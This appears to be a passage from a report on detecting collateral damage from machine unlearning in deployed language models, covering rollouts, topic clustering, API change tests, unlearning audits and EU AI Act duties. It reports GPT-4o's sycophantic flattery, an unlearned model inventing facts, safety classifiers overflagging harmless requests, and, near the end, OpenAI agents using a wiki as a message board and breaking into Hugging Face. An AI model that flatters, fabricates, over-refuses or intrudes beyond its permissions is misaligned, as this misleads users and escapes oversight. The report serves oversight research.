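| Everything | 2.000% → 2.038% | 2.1 million | 2.1 million |
| The topic | 2% → 40% | 14 | 14,000 |
| The topic, corrected for 1,000 topics | 2% → 40% | 43 | 43,000 |
| A group ten times as wide as the topic | 2% → 5.8% | 403 | 40,000 |
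| The topic, negative ratings only | 0.04% → 0.8% | 1,130 | 1.1 million |

Relying on negative ratings loses most of the advantage of sorting by topic, and ratings would do worse in practice because users also mark down good answers. Automatically grading a sample is therefore likely to find damage much sooner than waiting for ratings.

The formula is rough at such small counts. It assumes at least several failures in each group, but with 14 conversations the original model would fail 0.28 times on average. Fisher's exact test, which works directly from the counts, would detect this change only a little over 60% of the time with 14 conversations, and about as often with 43 at the stricter level. Reaching 80% would take about 18 conversations, or about 50 at the stricter level.

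If a service with ten million conversations a day gives the unlearned model to 5% of its users, the trial group produces 500,000 conversations a day. At that rate, the provider could check the topic after two or three hours, but the overall comparison would take more than four days, well beyond the recommended 48 hours. If only one conversation in 100,000 were on the topic, the group would produce five a day, and collecting 50 would take ten days.

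### Sorting conversations without reading them

These comparisons require the provider to know what each conversation is about, but users don't expect staff to read their chats. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's automated system for finding this out. A model summarises each conversation, for example as a request to debug code, and leaves out private details. The system turns the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones with k-means, a standard clustering method. A model then writes a title and description for each group. The system drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any description that still contains private information. The system arranges the remaining groups into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse.

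To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private data in the final groups. Sorting 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

An analyst can colour the groups by the share of refusals, which is very close to what a provider would need after unlearning. Anthropic has done something similar with its safety classifiers, separate programs that flag harmful conversations. For each group, Tamkin and colleagues compared how often the classifiers flagged conversations with how concerning a model rated them. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the researchers found harmless groups that the classifiers wrongly flagged, including help with CVs, security-related programming questions,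 and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. This is the best published evidence that grouping live traffic by topic can reveal harmless requests caught by a safety measure. The programming questions also resemble requests that a model might fail after unlearning cybersecurity.

Anthropic also ran Clio after the October 2024 release of a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer, to look for unanticipated risks. A provider would watch an unlearned model most closely in the same period after its release.

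Small topics can still disappear from the summaries. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio groups rare topics poorly, can't identify rare behaviour, and can't prove that a pattern is absent. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum group size. For a topic that accounts for one conversation in 100,000, reaching 50 would take a sample of five million, which would cost about $2,400 at the 2024 price. In a smaller sample, the topic would be left out or absorbed into a broader group, where the damage is harder to see.

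For its safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the size limit and restricts the results to a few authorised staff. A provider could do the same to look for collateral damage, but giving up some privacy to find lost abilities seems harder to justify than giving it up to catch abuse.

### Faults that the providers' own checks missed

Four provider reports describe how such checks performed when a product got worse, though none concerns unlearning. The first covers a training update, the next two cover faults in serving software and product settings, and the last covers a behavior that a model learned in training.

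In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but no test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

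OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made its sycophancy clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

The trial group did not help here because people tend to like being agreed with and so give a sycophantic model good ratings. An unlearned model that replaced a lost fact with a confident invention, as Pope and colleagues saw the Harry Potter model do, could also get good ratings. OpenAI has since said that it will let staff impressions block a release even when the ratings are good, and that it may add a trial phase for volunteers who want to give direct feedback.

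The second report is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software lowered the quality of Claude's answers, although the model's weights had not changed. The first fault sent some requests to servers meant for very long inputs, affecting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, a hidden compiler bug, could make the model discard the most probable next word.

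Anthropic's benchmarks, spot checks and canary groups did not reveal the problem. Anthropic says its evaluations missed it partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and still completes the task. Users began to complain in early August, but staff couldn't tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback until late that month. Anthropic fixed the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after it began.

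Sorting by topic might not have exposed the routing fault, because the fault depended on which server received a request. Each user's requests also tended to go to the same server, so a few users got many bad answers and others got none. A provider should record the server and software version with each answer. In a staged release, it should also count affected users, because 50 failures from one person are much weaker evidence than 50 from different people.

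Anthropic's 2026 report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's coding assistant, again with no change to the weights. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to speed up answers. On 26 March, a bug made the assistant repeatedly forget its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. On 16 April, a new line in the system prompt limited the length of answers. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April.

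Staff use and internal tests did not reproduce the complaints at first, partly because other experiments hid the forgetting bug in most staff sessions. The length limit had passed several weeks of testing, but when engineers removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, they found a 3% drop on one test. The changes affected different users on different schedules, so together they looked like a vague general decline. A provider that unlearns something in the same week as it changes the system prompt would have similar trouble telling the effects apart. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the public version. It also plans broader tests for every prompt change, and waiting periods and gradual releases for any change that might make the model less capable.

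The fourth report, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), shows that dividing traffic in an unexpected way can be useful. It explains why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins. After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that its tone was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher asked colleagues to include "goblin" in their check of the model's verbal habits. They found that ChatGPT's use of the word had risen by 175%, which did not seem alarming at the time. Months later, OpenAI found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, which made the word about 78 times as common per response there as elsewhere.

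A reward used in training that personality caused the habit, which had also spread to answers given without the personality. A provider watching an unlearned model should compare failures by language, product setting and customer type as well as by topic.

### Deciding when to roll back

The provider should write down its criteria before the release, since it will be tempted to excuse bad results afterwards. In the earlier example, a topic with 0.1% of traffic gets 500 conversations a day in the trial group, and about 10 of them fail at the normal rate of 2%. Suppose the provider investigates any topic with 25 or more failures in a day. Across 1,000 such topics, the chance of a false alarm is about 4% each day. A topic whose failure rate rose to 6% would trigger the rule on about 85% of days, and one at 40% would almost certainly trigger it.

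The threshold should be lower for some subjects, because a wrong drug dose does more harm than a clumsy poem. There is no generally accepted figure. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* treats trial length and rollback margin as variables to test by experiment, rather than accepting engineers' rules of thumb. The GPT-4o case suggests that a repeated concern from experienced testers should also be enough to pause a release while someone designs a test for it.

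Restoring a model's old weights may not return the product to its earlier state. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* recommends recording everything a released model depends on, such as its data transformations and search indexes, and rolling it all back together. For an unlearned model, this includes the system prompt and any output filter that the provider changed along with the weights. If the provider removed a filter because the unlearned model no longer needed it, restoring only the old weights would make the hazardous knowledge available again without that filter.

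Rolling back an unlearned model also restores the removed content, whereas a provider can roll back an update like GPT-4o's with little downside. If the content was hazardous knowledge, the provider could restore the original model with strict filters while it tries another unlearning method. If the content was removed because a person requested its deletion, the provider may not be allowed to serve the old model at all.

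### Testing around data that the provider had to delete

Erasure requests also make monitoring harder, because a duty to erase may require the provider to delete some or all of the material it would use to check for collateral damage afterwards. The provider would want the deleted text so that it could write questions about nearby subjects and decide whether a failed question concerned the removed material. It would also want the original weights for comparison, but these still hold the data, and old conversations to replay, which may mention the person whose data was removed.

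The provider can do some of the work before deleting the original model. It can replay a sample of traffic through both models, write and test the nearby questions, and then keep only counts, such as 14 failures among 700 questions about vaccine storage. These counts need not identify anyone. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* suggests keeping answer distributions as a reference for later versions. But the counts only cover topics that the provider thought to count. If a new kind of complaint arrives six months later, the provider can no longer test it on the original model.

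Kassem and colleagues' method of comparing activations doesn't require the deleted text, but the provider would have to finish the comparison before deleting the old weights.

Privacy-preserving topic analysis can miss the damage caused by deleting personal data. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, removing some people's private details also erased those of others, so such deletions are likely to damage facts about other people. Clio removes names by design, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that this may hide groups of conversations about some public figures or organisations. If a model lost everything it knew about one mayor, the analyst would see at most a slight rise in failures in a group about local politics.

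Engineers who investigate a failure may face similar restrictions. During the 2025 faults, Anthropic's privacy rules limited when its engineers could look at users' conversations, particularly those not sent in as feedback, which made the bugs harder to reproduce. A conversation attached to a user's complaint may therefore be the only full example of a failure that engineers can examine.

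## Checks by outsiders

Customers, researchers and outside auditors usually have neither the original weights nor the provider's logs. They can send questions and study the answers, and some services also return token probabilities. This access is often enough to show that a model has changed, but rarely enough to show that unlearning caused the change or that the change did harm. Researchers have tested commercial services for undisclosed changes, but the audits of unlearning described below cover only small models that the researchers altered themselves.

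### One name, several models

A model's name doesn't reliably show whether the model has changed. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in its API from May 2024 while the model behind it went through several versions. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine model providers and seven hosting companies disclose about such changes. All nine providers offered dated or numbered names. Five documented a way to stay on a fixed version, and two published a list showing which fixed version each general name currently points to.

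None of the nine providers gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their questions was the one described in its safety report. So if a provider reports that an unlearned model kept its MMLU score, a customer can't check that the score belongs to the model they are using. Six of the nine also had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that could discourage independent tests. One person scored the providers using public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author then checked the evidence.

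### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same questions. OpenAI offered the versions under separate dates, so outsiders knew there had been a change. On 1,000 questions asking whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

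Critics disputed the common view that GPT-4's fall in accuracy proved it had become worse at mathematics, and the study's own figures partly support them. Half of the numbers tested were prime, and the June version called 98.7% of all the numbers composite. (The paper prints the total as 99.7%, but its two parts add up to 98.7%.) It was right about 99.8% of the composite numbers and 2.4% of the primes. This means its score depended on the mix of numbers in the test, and would have ranged from nearly perfect with only composites to almost zero with only primes.

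The prompt also asked the model to reason step by step. The March version's answers averaged 638 characters, and the June version's averaged 4. Without that instruction, even the March version scored just 59.6%, so much of the fall came from the June version no longer writing out its reasoning. It might still have done so with a different prompt. Outsiders checking for damage from unlearning face the same difficulty, because worse answers can mean lost knowledge or only a different way of answering.

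*ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks monthly and daily. It describes how the answers changed but explicitly does not try to explain why.

### Comparing two samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether two sets of answers come from the same model, so unlike a benchmark, it needs no correct answers. It measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then adds the average similarity among the old answers to the average among the new ones, and subtracts twice the average between old and new. The result is close to zero if the model hasn't changed.

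With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically caught changes such as lower numerical precision about 77% of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints (addresses where a company serves a particular model) offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. One company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

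In one laboratory experiment, they trained a Llama model on code for a single pass through the data. Their test still detected the change more than half the time when the prompts asked the model to continue Wikipedia passages. An outsider might therefore notice an unlearning update without knowing what the provider had removed. But the size of the difference between two versions' outputs is an imperfect guide to quality. On a coding benchmark, it explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between versions, partly because two models can fail in different ways.

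### A test statistic in steps

The simplest of the newer tests uses a single letter as its prompt. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, rely on services that return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the likeliest next tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests because servers process requests in changing groups, so a simple check for equality would raise constant false alarms. The test works as follows:

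1. Send the prompt "x" N times in an earlier period and N times in a later one. Each time, ask for one token of output and the log-probabilities of the likeliest candidates.
2. For each candidate token, average its log-probability within each period. If a response omits a token, use the lowest value in that response.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average those differences over all n tokens:

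S = (1/n) × (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|)

4. Mix the 2N responses, split them at random into two groups of N, and calculate S again. Repeat this many times.
5. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real one.

Suppose three tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.50, −1.60 and −2.30 in June, and −0.70, −1.30 and −2.40 in July. The absolute differences are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10, so their mean, S, is 0.20. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits of the pooled data give an S of at least 0.20, the p-value is 0.004. If nothing had changed between June and July, random splits would often give an S at least as large as the split by date.

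The researchers tested this method on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models. Its AUC for telling altered models from the originals was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for the test from Gao and colleagues. Checking one endpoint every hour for a year would cost about $0.14, compared with $332 and $146 for the other two. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

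*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the model's answers. It uses prompts on which two tokens are tied for first place. A model set to its least random mode normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then always gives the same token. If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, this would happen on all of them only about once in 1,000 checks.

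On altered versions of nine small models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year. The test from Gao and colleagues cost $67 to reach 0.88. The new method can't cover every service, since the researchers found tied prompts on only 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched.

### A change without a cause

Both methods have found changes in real services. The log-probability test ran every hour on 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The researchers had asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. In one case during the monitoring, the decoded tokens changed but the probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change in how the service split text into tokens.

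The tied prompts revealed eight lasting changes among 53 endpoints in 23 days. Only one had a direct documented explanation, in Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The test alone could not have distinguished a replaced model from lower numerical precision, a new system prompt or unlearning.

A customer who complains that an unlearned model has got worse may be using a different model, substituted by a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the test from Gao and colleagues to unofficial resellers that claim to offer well-known models. One reseller's versions of GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed from the official ones on mathematics and science benchmarks. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents another low-cost test for such services.

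*Real Money, Fake Models* warns that passing the test does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the sampled questions. For example, an output filter that blocks one person's name, like the one on ChatGPT in 2024, would not change the probabilities for "x".

To tell whether a change may have damaged a model, an outsider needs answers saved from before the change. A researcher could store the model's answers to several thousand varied questions, run the one-letter test every hour, and repeat the full set only when that test detects a change. If the new answers were worse only on virology, it would be reasonable to suspect unlearning. But a stricter safety filter could produce the same pattern, and only the provider could confirm the cause.

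### Checking the audit before the model

Auditors of unlearning often use membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a record was in its training data. They compare the deleted records with records the model never saw. An AUC near 0.5 means the two groups look alike, which auditors commonly interpret as successful forgetting. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, argue that this interpretation needs its own check, because the comparison records may differ from the deleted ones for other reasons.

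Researchers fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,000 records from one of two collections, ArxivMIA and BookMIA, and then treated 200 of the records as deleted. Because they controlled the fine-tuning, they could repeat it without those 200. The retrained model is therefore a known case of correct deletion, which any sound audit has to pass.

On ArxivMIA, the retrained models had AUCs of 0.474 and 0.473, inside the permitted range of 0.45 to 0.55. On BookMIA, the AUCs were 0.122 for Llama and 0.257 for Qwen, so the audit would have rejected models that had never been fine-tuned on the deleted books. BookMIA's comparison books came from a different pool than the deleted ones, chosen because the base model probably hadn't seen them in its original training. When Gulati and Wunder replaced them with unused books from the same pool as the deleted ones, Qwen's AUC rose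 to 0.523. They made this correction after seeing the problem and tried it only on Qwen.

The second step measures how much a model moves when nobody deletes anything. For a set of records P, they calculate

targeted shift(P) = (error of the unlearned model on P − error of the fine-tuned model on P) / (error of the retrained model on the forget set − error of the fine-tuned model on the forget set)

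where the error is the average negative log-probability per token. A value of 1 on the forget set means the same rise in error as retraining would cause, and a value near 0 on the retained set means little collateral damage. Suppose retraining raises the error on the forget set from 2.0 to 2.5, and unlearning raises it to 2.3. The shift on the forget set is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If unlearning also raises the error on the retained set from 2.0 to 2.05, the shift there is 0.1.

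| What happened to the fine-tuned model | Shift on forget set, ArxivMIA | Shift on forget set, BookMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned again on the same data with new randomness | 0.001 | −0.008 |
| Routine update on 200 new records | 0.132 | 0.063 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Retrained, then given the routine update | 0.911 | 0.947 |

On ArxivMIA, routine maintenance produced 13% as much measured change as a deletion, although it deleted nothing. An auditor who compared a model before and after such an update without controlling for maintenance effects could mistake the change for partial forgetting.

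### Judging removal and damage together

In the third step, a model's membership AUC must lie between 0.45 and 0.55. The shift must be at least 0.50 on the forget set and at most 0.20 in either direction on the retained set. Perplexity may rise by at most 10% on both retained and held-out text, and the training run must finish without numerical failure. Gulati and Wunder chose these limits as engineering tolerances before the confirmatory runs. Each method ran three times with different randomness and passed only if all three models met every condition.

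On ArxivMIA with Llama, the retrained model passed all three times. None of the approximate methods passed in any setting tested: a form of gradient difference, NPO with retained examples, and SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to match the original on retained records and differ from it on the forget set. Weak versions of gradient difference changed the model too little, and strong ones damaged it.

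The strong versions show why an audit of forgetting needs a test for damage. At four of seven strengths, gradient difference gave an average membership AUC close to chance, so the models would have passed a membership test. But their perplexity on retained text was between 13 and 49 million times that of the fine-tuned model. Averages over runs were also misleading: at one strength, the three models met the shift and perplexity limits on average, but only one model met both.

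This audit would catch broad collateral damage but could miss a knowledge hole. It averages the error over several hundred retained records and 300 held-out ones, all from the same collection as the deleted material. A model that passed on scientific abstracts could still have lost the ability to answer questions about cooking. The results also come from very small models, fine-tuned by training only a small set of added weights.

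### Other audits

Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical guarantee that no outcome is more than e^ε times as likely from the unlearned model as from a reference model that never saw the removed data. With ε = 1, that factor is about 2.7. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) test this guarantee in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*. Their auditor repeatedly trains and unlearns a model, randomly choosing each time which batches of data to include and remove, and then guesses which they were. Accuracy well above chance puts a lower bound on ε.

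For an image classifier, the bound was 79.5 with gradient ascent followed by further training, when the deleted images were a random sample. It was 142.5 with a method whose proof assumes a simpler kind of model, and about zero with a method whose proof is valid. But the bound for this last method stayed at about zero even when the promised ε was 100,000, which is almost no guarantee, so a low bound can also mean that the test is weak.

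If ε really were close to zero, the unlearned model would match the reference on every subject and so have no collateral damage compared with it. The audit can't establish this because it checks only for traces of the deleted data. Sarmasarkar and colleagues list accuracy on retained and new images beside some of their bounds, but accuracy doesn't affect the result.

In *SMI*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) raise another objection to membership tests. They argue that a failed attack doesn't prove forgetting, because the model can represent deleted records differently from both trained-on and unseen records. Their method estimates what share of the deleted records' representations resembles those of unseen data. It also measures only forgetting, not collateral damage.

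Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, ask what evidence a provider could give to the person who requested a deletion. The provider calculates how much less probable each record is under the unlearned model than under the original. The audit score is the AUC for separating forget-set records from retained ones using this gap. The score can be perfect even if unlearning has badly damaged the model. If the average gap per token were 10 nats for every forget-set record and 3 for every retained one, the AUC would be 1, even though tokens in the retained text would typically be about 20 times less probable than before.

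Tiwary and colleagues score retained performance separately from forgetting and from how easily an attacker can spot the deletion. They tested eleven methods on a benchmark of invented authors. None met all four criteria, and ten failed on retained performance. Their remedy first trains a model to widen the gap where it is too small, so a good audit score partly reflects training for the audit. It also has the original model draft each answer and rejects drafts with a large gap. Retained performance improved for nine of the eleven methods, but the service still used the original weights, which contain the deleted data.

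| Audit | What the auditor needs | Tests for collateral damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Gulati and Wunder | Both versions, the training data and retrained controls | Yes, on retained and held-out text |
| Tiwary and colleagues | Both versions | Yes, on retained data |
| Sarmasarkar and colleagues | The ability to repeat training and unlearning many times | No |
| Sun and colleagues | The model's internal representations, and records known to be in or out of training | No |

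### What each level of access permits

An outsider who can only question the model can detect a change and collect failures, but needs answers saved from before the change to show that any of those failures reflects something the model lost.

Output probabilities let outsiders detect smaller changes at lower cost. In principle, they could also help distinguish hidden knowledge from erased knowledge, as in Shone and Dunlap's comparison of full answers. But the services that return these probabilities list only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each step, so the words of a correct but suppressed answer may not appear.

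With the unlearned model's weights, an auditor can ask unlimited questions without the provider's system prompt or filters, inspect activations, and retrain the model briefly to see whether lost knowledge returns. They still can't measure a loss without the original model. They also can't tell from published weights what a hosted service runs. Eleven Llama endpoints, for example, differed from the published weights.

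An auditor with the versions of the model from before and after the update can compare their answers and internals and measure the change in error on any text. To separate the effects of unlearning from those of other updates, the auditor still needs controls such as those of Gulati and Wunder. The auditor can run these only with the provider's training data and procedure; otherwise the provider must be willing to run them.

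Access to both versions also creates a privacy risk, because anyone who has them and a list of candidate records can see which records' error rose most and were therefore probably deleted. In the experiments on retrained models, this method ranked deleted records above retained ones almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99. It is less precise when deletions are rare. Suppose a detector flags 95% of deleted records and 1% of the others. With one deleted record for every 100 others, slightly more than half of the flagged records would not have been deleted.

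## Who must watch, report and repair

An outsider who finds damage in a hosted model can't repair it, so the provider's legal duties matter a great deal. None of the laws described here mentions collateral damage from unlearning, but their general duties to keep a product accurate, monitor it and report serious incidents could still cover it.

An example can test these duties. Suppose a provider makes its general-purpose assistant unlearn dangerous virology, and the assistant then gives wrong answers about ordinary diseases. It tells parents that a child with measles stops being infectious when the rash appears. In fact, the child stays infectious for about four more days.

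### High-risk systems and general assistants

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest monitoring duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as tools that mark exams, rank job applicants or sort emergency calls. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on such a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must let them judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including an appropriate level of accuracy. If unlearning made an emergency-call tool misjudge calls about measles, its provider should discover the fault through this monitoring and would then have to correct, withdraw or disable the tool, even if nobody had been harmed.

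The general assistant probably has no such duty. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as reported in Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), a system is high-risk only if its intended purpose matches a use listed in the Act. An assistant with no listed purpose would not be high-risk, even if many parents ask it about measles.

A software firm that turns the assistant into an emergency-call tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the monitoring duty. The 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), require the original provider to tell such a firm about "known limitations and failure modes" and to give it technical access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its assistant into a high-risk system. A provider that never looked for collateral damage would also have no known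 failures of that kind to pass on.

### Dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The amending regulation, usually called the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk rules. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) and the legal text give these dates:

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties on new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| The same duties for models released before then | 2 August 2027 |
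| Commission guidance on monitoring plans for high-risk systems due | 2 September 2027 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as emergency calls and exams | 2 December 2027 (before the Omnibus, 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk rules for regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (before the Omnibus, 2 August 2027) |

The Omnibus did not postpone the articles on monitoring and incident reports. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* therefore treats them as applicable since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028. The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. So probably no provider will have an enforceable duty under either article until December 2027.

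Unlearning could end a system's exemption. Suppose a firm releases its emergency-call tool in 2026 and unlearns something from it in 2028. If this is a significant design change, the firm must meet all the high-risk rules, including a formal conformity assessment. Under the Act, "significant change" means in substance the same as "substantial modification", which covers unplanned changes that affect whether the system meets requirements such as accuracy. The firm may therefore need to measure the collateral damage before it can tell which rules apply. Guidelines on substantial modification are still in preparation, according to a Commission list published by IPEX, the information exchange of the EU's parliaments.

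The Omnibus also made the monitoring plan more flexible. The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template by February 2026, but now has to publish guidance with a voluntary template. As a result, providers can design monitoring to suit their products, but no official checklist will require them to compare a model's answers before and after a change to its weights.

### Models with systemic risk

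The general assistant may still be subject to the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which apply whatever the intended use. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has issued a reporting template for these providers, and filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

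Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to report deaths within ten days and serious harm to health within 15. They also agree to monitor their models after release for systemic risks, which must include help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A signatory that used unlearning to remove a model's knowledge of virology, to reduce the weapons risk, would need to check whether the removal worked, but the monitoring commitment doesn't require it to check what else the model lost.

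The code's rules on staff have the same gap. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing resources. All four responsibilities concern systemic risk, so a company could comply fully without making anyone responsible for the assistant's answers about measles.

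Recital 41 of the Omnibus says that such codes have limited legal effect and don't create a presumption that a signatory complies with the law. However, a provider may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, asking some providers how they monitor models already on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, whereas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mondaq describes the monitoring questions as part of a set on safety and security, and its account does not suggest that they covered lost abilities.

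### When a wrong answer becomes a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists these as death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A model that gives wrong answers has malfunctioned, but the malfunction is reportable only if it leads to one of these outcomes.

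The table applies the definition to the measles answer as its consequences get worse. It assumes that the high-risk rules are in force.

| What has happened | Emergency-call tool (high-risk) | General assistant on a model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| The system gives wrong answers, and nobody relies on them | No report, but the provider must correct the tool if it no longer meets the accuracy requirement | No report and no specific duty to correct |
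| Someone relies on an answer and suffers no serious harm | Same | Same |
| Someone suffers serious harm to health | Report within 15 days of learning of it | Report without undue delay; the code of practice sets 15 days |
| Someone dies | Report within ten days | Report without undue delay; the code sets ten days |

The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the deadlines for reporting incidents with high-risk systems. They can start when the organisation using the system learns of the incident, even if the provider doesn't yet know. If the emergency-call tool also counts as a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and reports of harm to health fall under medical-device law.

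Harm to a person therefore changes the answer only if somebody connects the harm with the model. Suppose a parent follows the assistant's advice and sends a child back to nursery, where another child catches measles and becomes seriously ill. The word "indirectly" arguably covers this. But reporting depends on the provider's awareness, and the provider sees only an ordinary conversation. The hospital doesn't know about the chat, and the parent may never suspect that the advice played a part.

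Harm spread over many users is harder still to report. The service in the earlier example gave about 4,570 bad answers a day on a damaged subject. If one in 100,000 of those led to serious harm, about 17 people a year would be seriously harmed. The provider could calculate this from its own monitoring data but be unable to identify any of the victims, so it would have no particular incident to report. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance for focusing on single occurrences and one-to-one causes. The paper is about groups of interacting AI systems, but its criticism also applies to thousands of wrong answers from one model.

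In September 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on its draft guidance and reporting template for serious AI incidents (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft covers only high-risk systems, so it wouldn't clarify the duty on general-purpose models even if adopted unchanged.

Recent cases show that this duty is uncertain even for much more dramatic events:

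- In September 2026, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used a German wiki as a message board.
- The company filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) notes that the law isn't entirely clear on how severe an incident must be.
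- Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

If experts disagree about events like these, few providers will volunteer a report about wrong answers on measles.

A provider that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover under the high-risk rules, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). After a report, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. An engineer who wants to test a theory by training the unlearned model on the failing questions should therefore save a copy of the weights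 and notify the authorities first.

### Personal data, contracts and compensation

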